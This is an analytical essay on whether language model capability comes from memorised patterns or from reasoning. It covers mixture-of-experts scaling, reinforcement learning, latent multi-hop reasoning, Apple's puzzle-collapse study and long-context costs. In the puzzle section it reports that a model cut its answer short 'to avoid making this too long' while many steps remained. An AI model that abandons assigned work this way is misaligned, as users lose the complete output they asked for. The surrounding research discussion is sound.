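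Stored rules can therefore be part of a general algorithm. A child who has memorised the hundred sums of two single digits and one rule for carrying can add numbers of any length on paper. Those sums and that rule cover all one million pairs of numbers below 1,000. The "branches" claim holds only if the number of rules a model needs keeps growing roughly as fast as the variety of problems it solves.

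None of these studies tests that, because none measures how the number of rules changes as a model grows. But an experiment on a very small network shows that the number of parameters alone doesn't determine whether a network stores answers or computes them. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network on addition that wraps around after 112, like a clock with 113 hours. It first memorised the training examples and failed on new ones. With further training it developed a trigonometric method that worked on new sums, and the memorised answers then faded. The number of parameters stayed the same throughout, so the change came from training alone.

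### More experts

"Branching" is most literal for a mixture of experts, because developers can add parallel paths without increasing the number of parameters that process each token.

*Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) compares how adding experts affects memory and reasoning. As the number of experts grew, the models kept improving at tasks that depend on remembering, but their reasoning levelled off. The paper also proves that there are graph problems (questions about sets of connected points) that no number of experts of a certain width can solve, although a slightly wider ordinary network can. Extra experts give the model more room to store information, but each token still passes through a path of the same width.

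Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) found a compatible result in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*. Among models that predicted text equally well, those that did more computation per token reasoned better. Models did better on memory tasks as their total number of parameters grew, but they reasoned best at a particular ratio of training text to parameters. Below that ratio, a model had too little text for its size. Neither reinforcement learning nor more computation at test time changed the pattern.

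Li's fact questions give a similar result. Across 41 mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters explained 67% of the variation in recall, and the number of active parameters explained 41%. Benjamin and Lawrence note that this gap is partly an artefact, because most of the models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, too narrow a range to explain much of the variation. But they confirm that a mixture-of-experts model with 600 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, recalls facts about as well as an ordinary network with 600 billion parameters, not one with 37 billion.

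The sceptics' claim is strongest here, because adding experts and changing nothing else mostly improves memory. But the same studies found that reasoning improves when more parameters process each token, so the claim doesn't hold for parameters in general.

### Does reinforcement learning add anything new?

A related claim concerns the training that comes afterwards. If pretraining stores all of a model's patterns, then reinforcement learning, which adds no parameters, might only teach the model to choose better among answers it could already produce. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued for this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*

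"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, and counted a problem as solved if any of several attempts was right. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original "base" models overtook them with dozens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The base models also assigned fairly high probability to the reasoning that the trained models wrote, which suggests that the training hadn't introduced it.

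For example, suppose a base model solves problem A on 5% of attempts and problem B on 1%. Reinforcement learning raises A to 60%, but B drops to zero because the model rarely found the solution to B during training and stopped using that approach. The trained model is far better on a single attempt. But given 500 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will solve only A.

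One reply is that many of the base models' successes were lucky guesses. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as correct only if both its reasoning and its answer were right. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead on recent contest problems even with many attempts. Yue and colleagues had checked some of the reasoning by hand and found valid solutions among the base models' answers to hard problems, so luck explains part of their result but probably not all of it. Wen and colleagues used another language model to judge the reasoning, which introduces its own errors.

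Another reply is that the training was too short or too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), NVIDIA researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the base model failed however many attempts it got. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the claim more directly by inventing operations on strings of letters that no model could have seen. They first taught a model the individual operations, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two of them. The model gained a new ability to combine operations, which extended to combinations of more than two that it had never practised. When they instead trained it to copy correct solutions to the same problems, it didn't generalise in this way.

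The phrase "answers it could already produce" also needs a limit on the number of attempts. A language model gives every token some probability above zero, so in principle it can already write any proof. Suppose that a solution takes 1,000 tokens, that only one text will do, and that the model gives each correct token the same probability. The chance of writing the whole solution is then

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004, but 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

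Raising per-token accuracy from 99% to 99.9% can fairly be described as "choosing better", and it raises the chance of getting 1,000 tokens in a row right from about one in 23,000 to about one in three. Real problems have many acceptable solutions, but the same multiplication applies to any long chain of steps that all have to be right. For someone without a checker to pick out the rare success, the two models don't have the same ability in any useful sense.

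Figures from the largest developers show how much training after pretraining can add. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's pretraining losses in December. Jared Kaplan, whose 2020 scaling law had favoured bigger models, is now the company's chief science officer. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) lists the losses beside each model's score on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks:

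| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measure loss on different text, so loss can be compared only between models from the same company. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) adds that the index scores come from tests with different configurations. Even so, o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI called its largest model when it appeared in early 2025, had no reasoning training but scored ten points higher than GPT-4o, so more pretraining also helped, though less than reasoning training did.

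These scores don't refute Yue and colleagues, who also found large gains on single attempts. Refuting them would require giving the base models hundreds of attempts, and the companies haven't published such results. But Yue and colleagues studied fairly small open models after modest amounts of reinforcement learning, whereas Anthropic, according to 机器之心, uses thousands of training environments. Their result is therefore weak evidence about the limits of reinforcement learning, although it is good evidence about what light training does.

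### What size adds besides storage

A good way to test whether size improves reasoning is to compare models from one family on problems that don't require obscure facts. Kim, Ewer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Not All Bits Are Equal* with the Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They asked how to get the best accuracy from a fixed amount of computer memory. The memory has to hold both the parameters and the stored keys and values of past tokens, so a developer can use it for a larger model or for longer reasoning.

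On contest mathematics, a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 6,000 tokens beat one with 0.6 billion parameters and 18,000 tokens, though both setups need about 2.6 gigabytes. A compressed version of the 4-billion-parameter model did better with 10,000 tokens than the 1.7-billion model did with 18,000. Even three times as many tokens weren't enough to make up for the difference in size, which suggests that the smaller models lacked more than room to write out their steps.

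The comparison between the two smallest models is especially useful because both have 28 layers, so the larger one takes the same number of steps per token but does more in each. Some of its advantage could still come from stored patterns for solving contest problems, but obscure facts are of little use in such a contest.

The advice reverses once a model's parameters take up about 4.2 gigabytes (4 billion parameters at 8 bits each). Extra memory then helps more when the developer uses it for longer reasoning, until accuracy levels off. With more than 10 gigabytes of memory, the best setups all used over 20,000 tokens. So a model seems to need a certain size before long reasoning is worthwhile. That agrees with the optimists' premise that stronger models get more from extra tokens, although these models are tiny by commercial standards.

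Kim and colleagues also found that knowledge and mathematics depend on parameters in different ways. Developers can shrink a model by storing each parameter less precisely, in 4 bits instead of 8 or 16. On science questions that depend heavily on knowledge, having many parameters at 4 bits usually worked best. In mathematics and programming, precision mattered more. The 32-billion-parameter model at 4 bits did worse than the 14-billion-parameter model at 8 bits, even though it took more memory. This difference would be hard to explain if mathematical ability consisted only of stored facts.

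*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compared a much broader set of models, grouped by how much computation their developers had spent on training. At any given token budget, the groups with more training computation scored higher. Extra tokens helped every group, but with diminishing returns. Past a certain budget they stopped helping, so a weaker model couldn't catch up by writing more.

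Below it, tokens can partly replace training. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the computation needs about 1.4 factors of ten more at test time to reach the same score. That is a multiple of

10¹·⁴ ≈ 25

The worked example gives a figure lower than 25, however. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the models with less training needed 1.6 million tokens to reach 70%, while those with ten times as much training needed 111,300, a factor of about 14. On a test of reasoning over long documents, the factor was about ten. Villalobos and Atkinson earlier estimated the exchange rate at between 10 and 100. All of these figures are rough, and 25 is best read as the middle of a wide range.

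Ruiloba Portilla counts tokens, which overstates the difference in computation because a smaller model does less arithmetic per token. If both developers follow the 2022 rule and increase parameters and training text in equal proportion, ten times the training computation produces a model about 3.2 times as large. A smaller model that writes 25 times as many tokens therefore does about 8 times as much arithmetic as the larger one. Users still pay for that extra arithmetic on every task, whereas the developer pays for training once.

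Another weakness of this evidence is that models trained with more computation also tend to be newer and to come from richer companies with better methods, so some of the gains attributed to training computation come from those methods. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day, so comparing them avoids most of this problem. Ruiloba Portilla found that the larger model scored higher on every benchmark at every token budget. It also gained about five times as much from each additional token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more per token on a test of simulated customer service. The larger model's advantage per token tended to be greatest on the hardest tests.

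Size may also determine which skills a model can learn at all. Ruiloba Portilla cites Huang and colleagues, who found that models below a critical size never learned the rare and complex tasks in their training text, even with unlimited data, because the common tasks used up their capacity. More parameters would then add abilities as well as facts, though a sceptic could reply that each rare skill is one more branch. Answering the sceptic would require problems that resemble nothing in the training text, and none of the benchmarks in these comparisons is guaranteed to contain them.

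### Training computation isn't size

These results don't isolate the effect of parameters, because training computation depends on the amount of text as well as on model size. The larger gpt-oss model has 5.6 times as many total parameters as the smaller one but only 1.4 times as many active ones, 5.1 billion against 3.6 billion. Its training took nine times as much computation. Since training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, the larger model must have been trained on roughly six times as many tokens. Its better scores could come from the extra experts, the additional active parameters, the longer training or a combination. The Qwen3 results are better evidence for the effect of size.

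Developers have been building smaller models relative to their training budgets. Ruiloba Portilla compared models' actual sizes with those recommended under the 2022 law and found that the ratio of actual to recommended size has been falling by about 42% a year. Companies train smaller models on more text because smaller models are cheaper to run. This would be a strange choice if added parameters were the main source of progress.

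Jared Kaplan now plays down training computation as well. According to 机器之心, he wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in models' capabilities over the past few years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the world's most capable, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outsiders have often overestimated the figure. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding that amount in any single training run. But he calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

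Kaplan's statement is evidence against the idea that developers can reach general intelligence just by enlarging today's design. It is much weaker evidence that language models are a dead end, because the algorithms it refers to made language models better. Those algorithms include improvements to the network and the training data, and they fit the moderate version of the optimists' case.

Separating the contribution of algorithms from that of scale is also hard. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) points out that many algorithmic improvements help little or even hurt in small training runs and become valuable only in large ones. In its hypothetical example, a mixture of experts makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient, but a run of 10²⁵ operations 4 times as efficient. A researcher who measured the gain in the large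 run would credit it to the algorithm, although most of it depends on scale.

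## What happens when a model has few tokens

Language models gain less from being larger when training text is scarce, but they don't collapse in the way some sceptics describe. They do fail sharply when they have too few tokens to work out an answer, though on many problems they recover once they can write out their steps.

### Few training tokens

The 2022 training law predicts what happens when text is scarce. Suppose a developer has only 1 billion tokens of text. The penalty for limited text is then 410.7/(10⁹)^0.28, or about 1.24, however large the model is. Only the penalty for limited size can shrink:

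| Parameters | Loss of an ideal predictor | Penalty for limited size | Penalty for limited text | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.69 | 0.35 | 1.24 | 3.28 |
| 10 billion | 1.69 | 0.16 | 1.24 | 3.09 |
| 100 billion | 1.69 | 0.07 | 1.24 | 3.00 |
| 1 trillion | 1.69 | 0.03 | 1.24 | 2.96 |

With 1 billion training tokens, a larger model never does worse, but the gains from size run out, and even an infinitely large model would have a loss of 2.93. Going from 1 billion to 1 trillion parameters lowers the loss to 2.96. That is like going from a choice among 27 equally likely tokens to a choice among 19, a modest improvement for a thousandfold increase in size. The 1-billion-parameter model could reach the same loss by training on 2.9 billion tokens, with less than a three-hundredth of the arithmetic the larger model needs.

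However, the formula couldn't show a larger model doing worse, because both penalties can only shrink. It describes models trained on each piece of text about once, and both 1 billion tokens and 1 trillion parameters are outside the range Hoffmann and colleagues tested. A developer who is short of text would normally train on it several times. A large network can then memorise the text, so its loss keeps falling on that text but rises on new text. Researchers call this overfitting, and it is the closest thing to a collapse from too little training text.

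In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that training on the same text up to about four times was almost as good as training on fresh text. The benefit of further passes fell quickly and was gone by about 40.

Overfitting also depends on the training method. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Konwoo Kim, Suhas Kotha and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens. With standard settings, adding parameters or passes over the data eventually made the models worse. Larger models kept getting better when the researchers used about 30 times the usual weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero and so discourages memorisation. Combining several separately trained models helped further, and they estimated that their best recipe needed about a fifth as much text as their baseline.

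A shortage of training text is therefore a real obstacle to progress through size alone, but better training methods can reduce it.

### Why immediate answers have a limit

Tokens matter in a different way after training. A prompt might list 1,000 numbered boxes, each containing the number of another box. The model has to start at box 17, go to the box whose number is inside, and repeat this 500 times. It can't find the 200th box until it has found the 199th.

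A network could take a partial shortcut. It could work out, for every box at once, where two steps lead, then combine those results to get four steps, then eight. Nine rounds of doubling would cover 500 steps. But longer chains need more rounds, and the network has a fixed number of layers, so a model that answers immediately will run out of layers if the chain is long enough.

The model can remove this limit by writing down each box number as it reaches it. Each forward pass then only has to read the latest number, look it up and write the next one. A chain of 500 lookups takes 500 passes, and a longer chain takes more passes but doesn't need more layers.

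Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much different amounts of writing add. Transformers are the type of network behind today's language models. The amount of writing is relative to the length of the input, n tokens:

| Tokens written before the answer | What the model can solve in principle |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve |
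| About log n (roughly 10 for an input of 1,000 tokens) | Barely more |
| In proportion to n | Any task that involves reading the input once while keeping track of a fixed number of possible states |
| A fixed power of n, such as n² or n³ | Every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that is a fixed power of n |

The limits on immediate answers depend on conjectures that most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. The results about what a model gains by writing before it answers also assume a slightly idealised network. They show that some setting of the parameters would solve each problem, but not that training would find it. Merrill and Sabharwal note that running a large network as many times as these results require could be impractical.

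Still, the theory supports the earlier distinction between tokens a model reads and tokens it writes. According to *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a longer document makes the computation wider, but only written tokens make it deeper.

### Taking away the written steps

He and colleagues tested this with a task that resembles repeatedly turning an object. The object has 60 possible orientations, and the model has to name its final orientation after a series of rotations whose order matters. Random guessing is right 1.7% of the time.

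Small networks that learned to write down the orientation after every rotation were right every time, even with 128 rotations. When meaningless filler replaced the written steps, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%. Other networks learned to answer without writing anything, although their training showed them the correct orientation at every step. Adding layers let these networks track more rotations, but only up to a limit: about 8 with two layers, 30 with four, and 110 with eight. These limits hardly changed when the series got longer.

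The researchers also trained networks to write down only some of the orientations, so that each written step had to cover several rotations. None did better than guessing. Yet four-layer networks had tracked about 30 rotations in a single pass, so they should have been able to track two or three per step. This failure looks more like a problem with training, which evidently doesn't always teach a network what it could do in principle.

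The same caution applies to full-sized models. Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters scored at most 3% when they didn't write out their reasoning, even on only four rotations. Fixed depth can't explain this, because they did just as badly on versions of the task that a single pass could solve in principle. With reasoning, the largest model scored 62% on four rotations and 29% on eight. Beyond eight, no model scored above 7.5%, even with reasoning.

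Without written reasoning, models lose much, but not all, of their accuracy on school and contest mathematics. He et al. took four open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and replaced their reasoning with filler. On MATH-500, a set of contest problems, accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points, but the models still solved between 13% and 33% of the problems. The largest model solved the most, so larger models can do more without written reasoning, although the share of problems that needed it was about the same at every size. On the harder AIME 2024 contest, Qwen3-32B lost 82 points.

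These drops may exaggerate how much the models depend on writing out their reasoning. Their developers trained them to reason before answering, so replacing that reasoning with filler puts them in an unfamiliar situation. A model trained to answer immediately might do better.

Another experiment shows that the content of the reasoning matters as well as its length. Shuffling the sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, presumably because the model could still find the sentence that stated the answer. But shuffling the individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as deleting the reasoning.

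### Chaining facts without writing

Some recent models are much better than earlier ones at combining facts in a single pass. Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026) measured this with questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. The model has to recall that Tesla died at 86, then that element 86 is radon, without writing down the first fact. Greenblatt chose the questions so that always giving the most common answer would score less than 5%.

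| Model | Two facts in a chain | Three facts in a chain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Every model was at or near chance with four facts. Progress has been uneven, since Opus 4 did better than its successor, Opus 4.5. The Gemini figures are less certain because Google doesn't let users turn off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt used a workaround and counted any answer with visible reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance the model sometimes reasoned without showing it.

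For the Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro scores in the table, Greenblatt added filler after the question, in the form of the numbers from 1 to 300. This raised Gemini's score on three-fact questions from 18% to 34%. Filler can't make the computation deeper, because the model doesn't write the filler tokens itself. But it gives the network more positions to compute with in parallel, which may make each lookup more reliable. The improvement is compatible with the theory, since a network with dozens of layers is deep enough to chain two or three facts.

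An experiment with Opus 4.5 suggests that recall is a bigger obstacle than depth. Greenblatt put tables of all the relevant facts into the prompt, so the model only had to find the matching entries. When the prompt repeated the question and tables several times, Opus 4.5 followed chains of two or three lookups perfectly and got more than 75% of the four-lookup questions right. So it has enough layers for four lookups in a row. Chaining recalled facts is plausibly harder because a model often recalls a fact only in its later layers, which leaves few layers to recall the next one.

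How well a model knows the facts also matters. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models including GPT-4o learned invented facts through extra training. They failed to combine two invented facts without writing out their reasoning, but could combine an invented fact with one they already knew. This gives the sceptics some support, because a general ability to combine facts should work on new ones too.

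However, recent models can answer some of these questions, despite predictions that they never would. In January 2023, the AI researcher Leo Gao expected language models to keep struggling with them and proposed a test for 2026: without writing any steps, add the atomic number of uranium to the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro this question 128 times each, and both were right every time. A harder version asks for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Gemini got this right 80% of the time with filler, while Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 never did.

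### Small budgets can reverse the ranking

Which model performs best can depend on the token budget. Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, gave four open models limits from 64 to 4,096 tokens on three tests. On school mathematics, LLaMA-3.3 70B led at 256 tokens, with 62.4% against 48.6% for GPT-OSS 20B. At 4,096 tokens, the smaller GPT-OSS led with 94.9%.

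The most surprising reversal was on graduate-level science questions. At 512 tokens, the smallest model, LLaMA-3 8B, scored highest with 21.2%, while the 70-billion-parameter version scored only 13.6%. Guessing would earn 25% on these four-option multiple-choice questions, but both models scored lower because the researchers counted unfinished responses as wrong. The ranking at this budget therefore reflects how quickly each model reached an answer more than how well it reasoned.

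Even 4,096 tokens were too few for some models. Qwen-3 32B, which reasons at length, ran out of tokens on 59.7% of the science questions, compared with 0.5% for LLaMA-3.3 70B. On MATH-500, GPT-OSS had the highest overall score at this limit, but Qwen-3 did best on the problems that all four models finished, with 86.7%. The overall score matters for a user who needs quick answers, but it doesn't show that Qwen-3 is worse at mathematics.

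Guedes de Souza and Panisson also report that models sometimes lost a correct answer when given a larger token budget, even after they excluded unfinished responses. This happened on roughly 3% to 19% of questions, depending on the model and test. They attribute it to overthinking, but they used a setting that should make a model produce the same text every time. If a response ends by itself after 800 tokens, raising the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 shouldn't change it, unless the prompt mentions the limit. Small variations in how the provider ran the models are a more likely cause. That would also fit the finding that different models rarely lost their answers on the same questions.

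The reversals between budgets are better supported, and several remained when the researchers compared only finished responses to the same questions. They are another reason to follow Noam Brown's proposal and report scores at several budgets, along with how often each model ran out of tokens.

### Apple's puzzles

The best-known evidence for a collapse comes from a study in which the models had plenty of tokens. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose difficulty could be increased step by step. It allowed up to 64,000 tokens and collected 25 attempts at each level of difficulty.

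In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles that minimum. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is also there. The other puzzles involve swapping two rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

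The researchers compared models with and without reasoning, including two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On easy puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On moderately hard puzzles, reasoning helped. On the hardest, both kinds of model failed completely. In the Tower of Hanoi, reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks.

The models also reasoned less as they approached the point of collapse, even though most of their budget was still available. Before that, they had written more as the puzzles got harder. The drop was clearest in OpenAI's o3-mini. When the prompt included a step-by-step method for solving the puzzle, the models still failed at about the same point.

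The number of moves alone didn't determine when a model failed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, but typically made an illegal one by about the fifth move of River Crossing. It failed the three-pair version, which takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the internet, so the models may have seen few examples. This is the study's best support for the view that models rely on stored patterns. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, Marcus took the results as further evidence that reasoning models can't reliably go beyond what they were trained on.

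### What the replies explain

Two objections to the original experiments were correct. Some of the puzzles had no solution, and some of the solutions were too long to write down.

According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), when the boat in River Crossing holds at most three people, the puzzle can be solved only if the number of pairs is at most one less than twice the boat's capacity. A three-person boat can therefore get up to five pairs across, but the Apple researchers also tested larger groups and counted every failure against the models.

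The other objection is that some answers were too long to fit within the token limit. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) estimates that each Tower of Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens to write. Fifteen disks need 32,767 moves, or about 330,000 tokens, over five times the limit. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, they almost always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran only a few trials, but they suggest that the models could produce the general solution.

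Shojaee and colleagues later removed the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, but the collapse remained. By Lawsen's own estimate, the final list of moves for eight disks needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges that most models failed well before the token limit, and suggests that they stopped because they expected the list to become too long. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". But stopping early explains incomplete lists better than illegal moves, and with eight disks, the first illegal move typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves.

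Small errors better explain why models fail at the Tower of Hanoi. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports a test in which researchers asked models for the first part of a ten-disk solution, with the disks labelled at random so that a memorised answer wouldn't help. Accuracy collapsed as the list of moves got longer, and the decline matched the curve expected from many small random errors.

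A simple calculation shows how this can look like a sudden loss of ability. Suppose that a model gets each move right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake. Its chance of completing the puzzle is 0.99 raised to the number of moves:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% |

The model is equally good at every move, but adding four disks takes it from usually succeeding to almost never succeeding. The Apple researchers argue against a similar explanation because DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when they removed the randomness from its choice of tokens. But a model that always picks its most probable token can still pick a wrong one, so this doesn't rule out accumulating errors. R1 did better with randomness, solving 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles instead of none.

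Accumulating errors don't explain everything. If a model is wrong by the fifth move of River Crossing, small errors have had little time to build up. Accumulating errors also don't explain why models write less on harder puzzles.

Longer context windows alone haven't removed the problem. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests of newer models on nine puzzles. The models include GPT-5 Pro, which has a 400,000-token window, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which has a million-token window. The paper reports that performance on the Tower of Hanoi again collapses sharply as solutions get longer.

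### Missing ability or missing room

Researchers can test whether a model failed because it had too few tokens by restoring the tokens and seeing whether it succeeds. By this test, a shortage of tokens explains most of the drop in mathematics performance when researchers remove a model's reasoning. It also explains the low scores of models that were cut off before they could answer. It doesn't explain the failures in Apple's study, because those models had tokens left and didn't use them.

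At least on the Tower of Hanoi, those models lacked the ability to carry out hundreds of simple steps without a mistake, which is different from not knowing the steps. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar gap for two leading models on problems that require working through many layers of a circuit. On the deepest problems, they were right 1% of the time when they had to do all the work in text, but got 44 out of 50 right when they could write and run code.

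Shojaee and colleagues object to using tools in such a test. They compare the test to a mathematics exam in which a student must integrate by hand so that the teacher can see whether the student understands the method. They also note that standard programs for their puzzles probably appear in the models' training text, which is a good reason not to infer much from a correct Tower of Hanoi program. But someone who writes a working program for a problem usually understands it better than someone who can only carry out the steps, so the exam comparison doesn't settle whether the test should allow tools.

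A person working out in their head which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death takes a moment, and uses the result of one thought in the next. A model that has to answer in a single pass can do this only within its fixed number of layers. Its reasoning tokens are closer to a person's silent thinking than to notes on paper, so a test that forbids them requires something that people don't do either. Failing such a test is therefore weak evidence against general intelligence.

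It is harder to blame a shortage of tokens for the failure on River Crossing. A patient person with a pencil can solve the three-pair version in 11 moves, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed with tens of thousands of tokens available. More tokens would not have helped, because the model broke the rules within a few moves and didn't recover.

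## Whether long contexts and long runs hold up

Apple's puzzles allowed models 64,000 tokens. Optimists want models to work for months and draw on everything they have seen in that time, which would require far longer contexts and runs. Long contexts are expensive, and models use them less well than the advertised lengths suggest. Models have done better on long runs than a well-known argument by LeCun implies, although nobody can currently measure very precisely how long a task the newest models can finish.

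### What a longer context costs

In the standard design, attention compares each token with itself and with every earlier token. For a text of n tokens that makes

1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2

comparisons, or about n²/2, and the network repeats them many times in every layer. A thousand tokens need about 500,000 comparisons and a million tokens need 500 billion. Doubling the text roughly quadruples the work.

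Attention's work grows with the square of the text's length, but the rest of the network's work grows only in proportion to it, so the square hardly matters for a short prompt. In Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, the parameters require about 140 billion operations per token, and attention adds about 2.6 million operations for every token already in the context. The two amounts are equal at about 53,000 tokens. The model's window is 128,000 tokens, but if it could take a million, the last token would need about 20 times as much arithmetic as the first.

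Memory is often the tighter limit. For each token, this model stores 8 keys and 8 values in each of its 80 layers. Each consists of 128 numbers, and each number takes 2 bytes:

2 × 8 × 80 × 128 × 2 ≈ 328,000 bytes

A million tokens would take up 328 gigabytes of memory, more than twice as much as the parameters. Ten billion tokens, Epoch AI's figure for eight months of screen recordings, would take up 3.3 petabytes, and the model would have to read all of it to produce each new token.

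Developers therefore change the design so that some layers attend only to recent tokens or a selected few, while others replace the growing store with a fixed-size summary. These changes save a great deal, but a fixed-size summary has to leave something out. Amodei may be right that length is an engineering problem, but developers can't solve it just by buying more memory.

### Why a model can lose track of a text it accepts

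A model can accept a million tokens and still use them badly. Part of the reason is the softmax step, which makes the attention weights sum to 1. Suppose that a single token matters and that its score exceeds the scores of n irrelevant tokens by s. Its share of the attention is then

eˢ / (eˢ + n)

If s is 10, the important token gets 96% of the attention among 1,000 irrelevant tokens but only 2% among a million. To keep that token's share from falling, the network has to separate relevant from irrelevant text more sharply, and it may not learn to do this if it trained mostly on short texts. Real networks are less fragile than this because they run many attention steps side by side. But a long text is also likely to contain more passages that resemble the right one and score almost as highly.

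For years the usual test was to hide a sentence in a long document and ask about it. Models scored almost perfectly, but they could often succeed just by matching words. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) made the test harder for 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. The researchers wrote eight versions of each hidden sentence, some close to the wording of the question and others only loosely related to it, and tested each version at eight text lengths and eleven positions.

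In short texts, the better models found hidden sentences even when these were only loosely related to the question. Accuracy fell as the text got longer, and it fell faster for the loosely related sentences. The question and the hidden sentence stayed the same, so the added text must have caused the decline. Where the sentence was hidden made no notable difference.

Chroma also added distractors, such as advice from a college professor when the question was about advice from a college classmate. One distractor lowered accuracy and four lowered it further. Claude models tended to reply that they couldn't find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one.

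Chroma makes software that finds relevant passages for AI applications, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long contexts are unreliable. But it published its code, and the experiment is well controlled. The models it tested are from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show how well the models of late 2026 handle long texts.

GPT-6 Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 when the software preserved its reasoning, which suggests that a current model can make very good use of a long record of its own work. The test doesn't measure whether a model can find and combine details scattered across a million tokens of someone else's text, which is a different skill.

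### Working around the window

One workaround is compaction, in which the model periodically summarizes its context. AISI used it in its token-budget experiment. But the model has to decide what to keep in each summary before it knows what it will need. If each summary has a 95% chance of keeping a particular detail, the detail has a 36% chance of surviving 20 summaries. A model that forgets a failed attempt may also repeat it.

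External notes avoid this loss because the model writes its findings to files and reopens them when needed, much as a programmer relies on the code, its tests and a log of changes instead of remembering every edit. But the model has to recognise that a relevant note exists and search for it.

In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Kraska and Khattab store the text in a programming environment, so the model never reads all of it. The model can write code to search the text, print parts of it or split it up. It can also call a copy of itself on one part, store the answer and combine many such answers with more code. The researchers report that this worked on inputs up to about 100 times the length of the model's context window, at a similar cost to ordinary methods.

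Splitting a text also avoids most of the attention work. If a model reads n tokens in parts of b tokens each, it makes about

(n/b) × b²/2 = nb/2

comparisons instead of n²/2. Reading a million tokens in 100 parts of 10,000 takes a hundredth of the comparisons.

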